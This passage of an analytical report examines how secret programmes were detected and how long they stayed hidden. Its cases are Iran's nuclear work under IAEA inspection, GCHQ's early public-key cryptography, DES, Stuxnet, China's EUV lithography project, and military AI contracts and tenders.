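Iran began its secret centrifuge programme in 1985 and received its first designs from Khan's network two years later. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a site at Natanz where Iran was building a large enrichment plant, though governments may well have known already. The National Academies note that public evidence of the programme was emerging by 1995, so the 17-year lag in the table overstates how long Iran kept it hidden.

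Iran argued that it had broken no rule by not declaring the Natanz plant. The original rules required a government to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Natanz had not reached that stage. This defence did not cover the material Iran had already used in undeclared experiments. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build, but in 2007 it announced a return to the old one.

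By then Iran had started building, or was about to start building, a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, probably because it had realised that others knew about it. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had followed the project for some time. Iran had designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make uranium for a bomb.

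Iran's work on weapons design left much less to see. Documents that reached American intelligence in 2004 described studies of explosives, detonators and a missile warhead. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003. The agency opened a new investigation in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, 2025). Inspectors used the Additional Protocol to take samples at suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) says there was clear evidence of past violations involving four undeclared locations, but no evidence of a current illicit programme.

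### How good the inspections were

Baker compares this record with those of other arms control systems. Standard safeguards without the Additional Protocol repeatedly missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. They also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. They did better at declared sites, where Baker finds no attempt to divert a bomb's worth of material, although Iraq's 1990 crash programme came close to such an attempt.

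Standard safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. Baker calls this combination nearly untested, because Iran is almost the only country known to have pursued weapons while applying it. The record also partly reflects which countries apply the protocol. Syria stayed out, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. A government planning to cheat has good reason to refuse the protocol, so its success among countries that accept it cannot show how well it would detect cheating by those that refuse. Inspectors still depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

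The National Academies' study examined how much a country could hide even under close inspection, and reached very different conclusions about new production and old stocks. According to the study, a complete secret weapons programme would very likely be detected early. Centrifuges were the main concern. A plant making enough uranium for ten bombs a year would need about 10,000 of them, but they would fit in a building of 10,000 square metres and draw only 300 kilowatts, much like an ordinary factory. A plant making enough for one bomb a year might release no more than a gram of enriched uranium in that time, too little for air samplers to detect across a large region.

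A stock left over from earlier production is much harder to find, since enough material for hundreds of bombs could fit in a house and needs few people to look after it. Accountants can estimate how much a country ought to have, but only to within about 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium. A country cannot safely hide that whole margin. In the study's example, a country has 100 tonnes and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tonnes. If it hides 0.4 tonnes, it has a 94 per cent chance of escaping statistical detection, but if it hides 2 tonnes, the chance falls to about half. On this basis the study estimated that Russia or the United States could each hide enough for several hundred weapons, Britain, France or China enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel or Pakistan enough for one or two at most.

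### Iran after the strikes

Until June 2025 the IAEA knew fairly accurately how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. On 12 June Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to a think-tank estimate reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). They also ended inspections at the bombed sites.

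The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms just before the strikes. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the stock would make about ten if Iran enriched it further, to the usual 90 per cent or so. This would need far fewer machines than starting from natural uranium. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by December 2026 they had not seen it for almost a year and a half.

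A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Since then the IAEA has reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. For the other sites it relies largely on commercial satellite images. These show bomb damage and, early in 2026, regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but they cannot show whether the uranium is still inside. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the agency as the first campaign began that it was taking "special measures" to protect its material. Iran has not said what those measures were.

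Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors have not visited Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they cannot say how many machines Iran could have kept elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) names a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild, but observers cannot tell from work on a tunnel entrance what is going in. Inspectors now have to find an existing stock as well as watch for new production, which is the harder of the two problems the National Academies describe.

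Diplomacy has not restored access. In June 2026, after the two sides had signed a memorandum to end the war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under attack or threat while the agency refuses to condemn the strikes, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

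## Secret codes and software: British and American cryptography, and Stuxnet

A new cipher may leave only a few typed pages in a safe, whereas Iran's hidden nuclear work left buildings, shipping records and uranium dust for outsiders to find. In the 1970s British and American cryptographers secretly made two of the most important discoveries in their field, and academics later made both independently. The dates therefore show both how long each secret lasted and how long it gave its owners an advantage. Sabotage software such as Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, is harder to hide than a cipher because it leaves copies of itself on the computers it attacks.

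### A lock that anyone can close

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces had to deliver huge numbers of keys safely, and almost everyone thought this was unavoidable. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found a way to avoid this. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* explains the method, called public-key cryptography, with padlocks. Bob hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and snaps one of the padlocks shut, and then only Bob can open it. The padlock represents a public key that anyone may have, and Bob's own key represents a private one.

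Ellis took the idea from a wartime report by the American company Bell Telephone, which proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, yet the two callers would not need to share a secret beforehand. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls working out in bed one night, in a few minutes, that written messages could be protected on the same principle. His proof used look-up tables far too large to build. In his secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis wrote that attempts at a practical version had failed but had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times". There is no known approval or budget for the work, so the date of this report serves as its start date.

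A practical method took almost four more years to find. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in number theory, and his mentor described Ellis's problem to him. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says he solved it overnight, within six weeks of arriving, and that it helped not to know how many colleagues had already failed. He needed a calculation that was easy to do but hard to reverse, and he chose multiplying two large prime numbers.

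With tiny numbers, Bob might choose the primes 5 and 7 and announce their product, 35. To send him the number 2, Alice raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. To recover the 2, Bob raises 18 to the 11th power, divides by 35 and takes the remainder. He needs the two primes to work out the power 11. He subtracts one from each prime to get 4 and 6, and chooses 11 because 11 × 35 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 × 6. It is easy to find the prime factors of 35, but doing the same for the product of two very large primes was far beyond any known method.

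Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, then found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They agree on a number x and a large number q. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when xᵃ is divided by q, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of xᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper who sees both messages has no easy way to work out the key.

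### The same results in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976 and published the key-exchange method that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, which is based on prime numbers and became a standard way to protect data on the internet. Ellis points out that Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

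| Result | GCHQ paper | Open paper | Lead | Kept secret until 16 December 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Almost 28 years |
| Encryption with prime numbers | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Key exchange | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months | 21 years |

The last lead was really longer, because Ellis says that Williamson wrote his method down much later than he thought of it.

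GCHQ disclosed the work in 1997 because Cocks was about to give a public talk on cryptography and expected questions about his past. Rumours of it were already circulating. According to Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie first heard of an earlier discovery in the early 1980s, after the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, said in a speech that his agency had found public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has confirmed that claim, and the director may have been thinking of the British work, which GCHQ had shared with its allies. Academics sometimes asked Cocks about the rumours, which he found awkward. On the day of the release, the American cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote in an email headed *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) that he had already heard "spook-types" use GCHQ's own name for the technique, "non-secret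 encryption".

Some historians doubted the dates at first. GCHQ had posted retyped versions of the papers online and would not release the originals, so outsiders could not rule out later changes. But Diffie accepted that Ellis's claim was probably correct. GCHQ published two more of Ellis's papers in 2016, including the one from January 1970, according to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016).

### What GCHQ did with its lead

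GCHQ never used the discovery while it was ahead. According to Cocks, the agency seriously considered it and concluded, correctly, that it would need special hardware and still be slow. This made it pointless, since the aim was to save money on delivering keys.

Others think GCHQ did not understand what it had. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that it missed digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from a particular sender. He also argues that it did not see the invention as a solution to managing keys. The second criticism is unfair, because Ellis had started from that problem and wrote in his 1970 report that setting keys remotely would be a "very profitable use". Signatures are a better example of what GCHQ missed. Businesses dealing with strangers obviously need them, but an army whose members share a chain of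 command has less reason to think of them.

Secrecy also left GCHQ without enough people to check the work. In his 1976 paper, Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove it secure and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Cryptographers come to trust a cipher when many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so no calculation on paper could have settled his doubts. An academic could have invited anyone to try to break the scheme.

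Western governments eventually benefited from the open research. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms control treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site were using RSA. Cocks learned from the same magazine that others had rediscovered his method.

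### The strange strength of DES

In 1973 and again in 1974, the American government asked industry for a standard cipher to protect its unclassified data. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but did not explain why parts of it were designed as they were, especially the eight S-boxes, which are tables that convert six bits into four.

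The missing reason was an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes the same key bits into both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ marks the positions at which two strings of bits differ. The S-boxes then scramble the difference, but some results are more likely than others. The attacker can work out the key by following a likely sequence of differences through the cipher's 16 rounds, using a great many pairs of messages.

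Coppersmith (1994) disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the T attack. They chose the S-boxes so that, for any given change in the input, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs would produce the same change in the output. The best remaining trail holds for two rounds about once in 234 attempts. An attacker has to follow it for twelve rounds, so the chance is 1 in 234⁶, or roughly 1 in 160 trillion. No attacker could realistically get a target to encrypt that many chosen messages.

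After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. It is unclear whether the NSA already knew the attack or learned it from IBM. Biham and Shamir (1990) described the attack publicly that July in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, about 16 years after IBM learned of it. Four years later, Coppersmith's paper disclosed that IBM had known.

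Thirteen years before the public rediscovery, outsiders already knew that the design of DES had an undisclosed reason. At a workshop in September 1977, outside scientists complained that they could not fully assess DES because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss certain sensitive information, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). A group at Stanford University had already worked out several of the hidden rules by studying the S-boxes.

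Many of them wrongly suspected a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The Senate committee found no tampering, but it found that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. An encyclopaedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL says that the agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64 and settled for 56, which left 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have. It was reasonable to be suspicious of an agency that had asked for this. The hints made sense only after 1990, when researchers could test DES against the new attack and found that its S-boxes resisted it much better than randomly chosen ones would have. The short key proved to be the real weakness. In 1998 a machine costing $220,000 found a DES key in a few days by searching through all the possible keys.

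Academics took so long to find the attack partly because so few of them worked on encryption. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the agency that now sets the standard, says there was little expertise in encryption outside government when the project began. Publishing DES helped to change that. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break it or to understand what the NSA had changed. By 1994 the open field, which had barely existed in 1974, had gone beyond what IBM's secret team knew. The Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui had found another attack, which needed less data, and as far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM had not designed fully against it.

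### Stuxnet: revealed by use

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings. No government has officially admitted making it, so its early dates are estimates. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported, from interviews with officials, that it was an American and Israeli project dating from 2006. Its makers reportedly tested it on the type of centrifuge that Libya had bought from Khan's network and later given up, and had wrecked at least one by the end of George W. Bush's presidency.

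Evidence from the software suggests a slightly earlier start. The American security company Symantec later identified an older version, which it describes in *Stuxnet 0.5*. Someone registered internet addresses for this version in November 2005, and a copy reached a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it. A Belarusian antivirus company reported the newer version in June 2010. Detection therefore came four to five years after the likely start, but only a year after the wave of attacks that began in June 2009.

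Private researchers who analysed Stuxnet learned a good deal about its makers without access to secrets. Symantec's team began work on 13 July, according to the company's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). The worm recorded details of each computer it infected and the time of infection, and investigators used these records to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, according to *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites* (McCaney, 2011). On 26 September the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner said on national television that the target might be the enrichment plant at Natanz, the Bushehr power station or both, according to his published timeline (2010).

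The case that a state made Stuxnet rested on the effort required and the lack of a profit motive. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in a later version of the dossier, list an unusual collection of components, including attacks on unknown flaws in Windows and the first known tool for hiding changes to an industrial controller. They estimate that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Whoever wrote it also needed detailed knowledge of a particular plant, and had no obvious way to make money from damaging it. This was strong evidence that a government was responsible, but not of which one.

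Using the worm also revealed the method. Langner warned in October 2010 that other attackers could copy it easily, without inside knowledge of their own. Every infected computer held a working copy of the weapon, whereas Soviet radar operators had learned little about the U-2 by tracking it.

Software can stay hidden even after it is used if its effects look like ordinary mistakes. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that made engineering and scientific software give slightly wrong answers (The Hacker News, 2026). In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) writes that a state, probably the United States, almost certainly built it, and that it was used against Iran. SecurityWeek notes that the name fast16 had already appeared in leaked NSA files. About 21 years passed before researchers publicly explained what the program did, although Iran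 may have understood sooner.

### Keeping a secret and keeping a lead

None of these projects needed a large workforce. Three people made the British discovery and the IBM team had ten named developers, so few people had to keep quiet, though more learned of the results later. The projects differed more in how they could be tested. Cocks could check his method with pencil and paper. IBM could calculate how well DES resisted the one attack it knew about, but could not test it against attacks nobody had thought of. Stuxnet's developers needed real centrifuges and, eventually, access to the target, and the attack on the target exposed them.

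The GCHQ dates show that a small team can keep an idea secret for decades, but also that the secrecy may be worth little. Academics had all three results by April 1977, and for the next twenty years GCHQ was mainly guarding the fact that it had been first. With differential cryptanalysis, the lead lasted for 16 of the 20 years of secrecy. The difference is most likely due to how many outsiders were working on each problem. Diffie and Hellman were already working on how to share keys, whereas few people outside government knew enough to attack a serious cipher. A secret advance in AI methods would have far more researchers working openly on the same problem than either of these did.

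This record may omit the longest leads, just as it omits undiscovered programmes. Ellis explained that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once keeping it clearly brings no further benefit, which in practice often means after someone else has published it.

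## Military AI and chip programmes that have already come to light

GCHQ could develop its ciphers with a few of its own staff, but armed forces now rely heavily on private companies for AI models and chips. Several recent projects came to light through those companies' employees, contracts and suppliers. Few of these projects were fully covert. The Chinese military openly advertised many of its AI needs, and the Pentagon announced its main AI contracts but not their terms. China did, however, hide the existence of a laboratory in Shenzhen that is trying to copy the machines that make the most advanced chips.

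| Project | Start | What came out, and when | Time from start | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmaking machine | About 2019 | Existence of a prototype, December 2025 | About 6 years | People with knowledge of the project |
| Chinese military AI purchases | Tenders from 2023 and 2024 | Requests, on publication | None | The military's own advertisements |
| Project Maven (US) | April 2017 | Google's part in it, March 2018 | 11 months | Google staff |
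| AI to find missile launchers (US) | Not public | Existence, June 2018 | Unknown | Officials and budget papers |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | July 2025 | Terms, September 2026 | 14 months | A lawsuit |

### China's secret lithography machine

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use very short-wavelength light to print fine circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip and let it do more calculations with the same amount of electricity, so makers of the most advanced AI chips depend on these machines.

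Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each costs around $250 million and has more than 100,000 parts. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML has never sold one there. Chinese factories use the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips.

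In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) disclosed that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished an EUV prototype early that year. Neither the project's budget nor the date Beijing approved it is public. The best available start date is 2019, because Reuters describes the project as the result of a six-year government effort and China began an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad that year. The state runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the firms and research institutes involved.

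The most important recruits were former ASML engineers, many of them born in China and recently retired. The 2019 campaign offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. One veteran engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to use those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building or even that its members were there. Huawei's chip staff often slept at work during the week, and their teams could not discuss their tasks with one another. Those doing the most sensitive work had limited use of their phones.

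About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and reassemble them, while a camera films each desk. Those who succeed get a bonus. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer.

Some of this work left public traces. A team led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An optics institute that worked on the prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website in March 2025. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's Chinese employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. Anyone who followed the industry could have concluded that China was working hard on EUV. But the prototype became publicly known only when people with knowledge of the project spoke to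 reporters, about six years after the project began and less than a year after the machine first ran. Western intelligence services may have known sooner.

### A prototype that had not made a chip

The Shenzhen machine does not yet meet this report's definition of a working prototype. It produces EUV light, but its essential function is to print working chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, written after July 2026, reports that it had not yet exposed a wafer. By then the project had run for about seven years and involved more than 3,000 researchers.

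Optics are the main obstacle. The machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. Mirrors must then focus that light with extreme precision, and the project has struggled to obtain optics as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The light is also too weak. Tom's Hardware describes two Chinese teams working on light sources. Lin's design converts 3.42 per cent of the laser energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML.

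The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Forecasts for commercial production are much later. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) gives a range of 2037 to 2039, by taking the Chinese prototype's date of 2025 and adding the 12 to 14 years that ASML took between comparable stages. These dates are compatible with the government's target, because a laboratory can make a few chips under controlled conditions years before a factory can make millions at an acceptable cost.

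The forecast is uncertain because ASML is the only precedent, and the result depends on which of its machines one treats as equivalent. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips came in 2019. Adding those 18 years to 2025 would give 2043. There are good reasons to expect China to be faster, since its engineers know which methods worked and can skip dead ends such as the xenon that ASML tried before tin. China also has former ASML staff, state money and AI tools that ASML lacked. But ASML could draw on Zeiss and the world's best chipmakers, while China's suppliers and factories have much less experience. Low and colleagues note that Chinese firms make less than 1 per cent of even the light-sensitive coatings used with the more advanced DUV machines, and have barely begun research on coatings for EUV.

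In September 2026, Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a reasonable estimate of how long China would need to catch up with ASML in EUV lithography. He also said that it was hard to gauge how fast China was progressing, according to 권 (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*. He should know better than almost anyone what the optics require, but he cannot infer from that what the Shenzhen team has built.

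### Boasts, rumours and an accusation

China has been more open about EUV since the Reuters report. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that the country was developing its own machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, demonstrated an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*), about a fortieth of the power ASML uses.

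*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Korean experts who see political motives behind such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may want to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded researchers have to show results and attract more money. Ahn adds that China announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Such publicity makes the secret project harder to assess, because outsiders have to separate real progress from claims meant to impress a ministry or a foreign government.

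Even careful readers of the same reporting can disagree about what a project is. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on Chinese lithography work codenamed Mount Everest. Low and colleagues describe it as an EUV-related project, but Tom's Hardware uses the name for a DUV machine that a Chinese chipmaker is testing.

The DUV work has also been secretive. In July 2026, reports named a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, as the maker of new domestic DUV machines. It planned to build about five that year and 20 in 2027. The news cut ASML's market value by roughly $44 billion, although nobody had shown a machine in public or released figures for its speed or accuracy. In September, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the leading Chinese DUV machine used lenses Zeiss sells only to ASML. If that is right, the machine depends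 on a foreign supplier that could notice where its products have gone.

American officials have suspected that a complete ASML EUV machine is running in China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised this suspicion with ASML executives in the first half of 2026, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. The company denied it. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so ASML argues that nobody could move one unnoticed, let alone run it. Officials who anonymously repeated the accusation refused to provide evidence, saying it was too sensitive.

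The inventory ASML gave the Americans lists 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). ASML has a commercial interest in being believed, but its claim is easier to verify than Iraq's was in 2003, because its customers can confirm where each machine is and counting 340 huge objects is far easier than measuring tonnes of uranium. The inventory does not show where the Shenzhen project got its parts. ASML says it has never sent specialised EUV components to China, but it cannot track everything its suppliers and customers have sold second-hand.

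### What the Chinese military asks for

The Chinese military publishes many of its requests for AI so that commercial companies will see them and bid. It is looking for suppliers it has never worked with before, because its traditional defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used this need for publicity to study what the military wants. They used keyword searches and a language model to identify more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the military had published in 2023 and 2024. A language model translated the requests and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, surveillance and targeting,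 and left most drones, robots and satellites for later work.

The requests were surprisingly explicit. Many were for software to help officers make decisions, which Chinese leaders see as a way to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict unrest from news and social media, find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, or make and detect deepfakes. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign that the military is experimenting widely and building prototypes quickly.

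That conclusion is plausible, but the sample is biased towards it. Classified tenders are missing, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. A large, slow and secret AI project would therefore not appear, even if it took most of the money. The researchers also did not count the requests in each category, because many are too vague or cover several tasks, so the study can show what interests the military but not how much it spends on each. The tenders have since become inaccessible online, and the researchers do not identify the individual documents they quote, so other people will find them difficult to check.

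A request also shows only what someone wanted. A tender for a system that controls 80 aircraft does not show that any company delivered one, that it worked, or that a unit still uses it.

CSET's later work found evidence of a more specific military interest in commercial models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes military requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek's model and support "intelligent attack". Another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. Civilian companies had already built these models, so the military did not have to develop them in secret.

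They also found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, powerful chips whose export the United States restricts, to use with two Chinese language models. An earlier tender was for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have access to other restricted Nvidia chips. Renting capacity this way would leave no imported hardware at a military site.

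McFaul and Bresnick use these requests to argue for tighter export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military could not rely on American chips and does not need them. The tenders refute the strong version of this claim, because some units wanted the chips. But sixteen H100s would fill only two ordinary servers, enough to run or adapt a model but far too few to train a leading one. Many other tenders required Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that they cannot tell how widely the military uses American chips, so it remains unclear how much its AI work depends on them.

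### Project Maven and the people who built it

In April 2017 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI. The military was recording far more footage than its analysts could watch, and image-recognition software could pick out objects such as vehicles and people for them to examine. By December the military was using the software in the campaign against Islamic State in the Middle East. The project went from approval to first use in about eight months, largely because commercial researchers had already made image recognition work and it mainly had to adapt their technology.

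The Pentagon spoke openly about Maven, but Google had joined the project without announcing it, and many of its employees did not know. Some who found out discussed it on internal mailing lists, and in March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported Google's involvement. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use, but in June it said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

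Unlike most workers on the Manhattan Project, Google's engineers could see what they were building. They could also talk freely to thousands of colleagues and change jobs fairly easily. Many had moral objections, which are more likely than carelessness to make people speak out. The exposure did not stop Maven. The Pentagon lost Google as a supplier after the protest, but other companies took over the work, and Probasco and colleagues now cite the Maven Smart System as a leading example of military decision-support software.

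### Missile launchers and redacted contracts

In June 2018 a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times disclosed that, alongside Maven, the Pentagon had several classified programmes to build AI that could warn of a nuclear missile launch and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The software would search satellite images and other data for signs that a crew was preparing to fire. More than half a dozen people, including American officials, described the research anonymously. A few details were already public in the Pentagon's budget, but in jargon so dense that hardly anyone had noticed them.

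Neither the budget nor the officials could show that the software would find a hidden launcher, and the report described success only as possible. The lack of proof matters more than usual for such a system, because a government that wrongly believed it could find every launcher might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

As with Maven, the Pentagon's most recent large AI deals were announced publicly, but their details were kept private. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the public statements about them were vague. The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

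The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four contracts provided for the company and the military to share information with each other, which made the partnership closer than an ordinary software sale. The prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the Pentagon now uses on its classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the extent of this cooperation had apparently never been described so explicitly before.

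Officials heavily redacted many of the papers. By September 2026 only OpenAI's contract for work on a classified network had come out, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalents from the other three. Such a lawsuit also works only where courts can order the military to hand over documents. It took 14 months to learn the terms of deals the Pentagon had already announced, and nobody could have made a similar request about a contract whose existence was secret.

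### Why purposes leak before results

Commercial suppliers were central to nearly all these disclosures, and none resulted from satellite photographs of buildings. A military that wants bids has to describe what it needs, a company that takes on secret work has to assign staff to it, and a laboratory copying a foreign machine has to find parts and people who know how the original works. Each step produces a document or involves someone who might talk.

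Suppliers usually know much more about a project's purpose than about its performance. A bidder has to know that the customer wants to control 80 aircraft, but only the customer and the winning company will see the tests. Employees who object to a project also talk mainly about its purpose. The Shenzhen prototype is a partial exception, because people close to it told Reuters that it produced light but no chips. That result was unusually clear and easy to describe. An insider at a military AI laboratory would find it much harder to explain how well a targeting model works in new conditions.

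These cases also over-represent projects that needed outside help. An agency that already had its own chips, used a freely available model and relied on staff with security clearances could avoid most of these traces, and little of its work would appear in public tenders or contract papers.

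## What made secret programmes fast or slow

Project Maven put image-recognition software to military use in eight months, while the Shenzhen lithography team has worked for about seven years without printing a chip. The table compares both with the earlier cases, ordered from fastest to slowest, with programmes that never produced a working prototype at the bottom. Aircraft are dated by their first flight, and a dash means there is no comparable staff figure.

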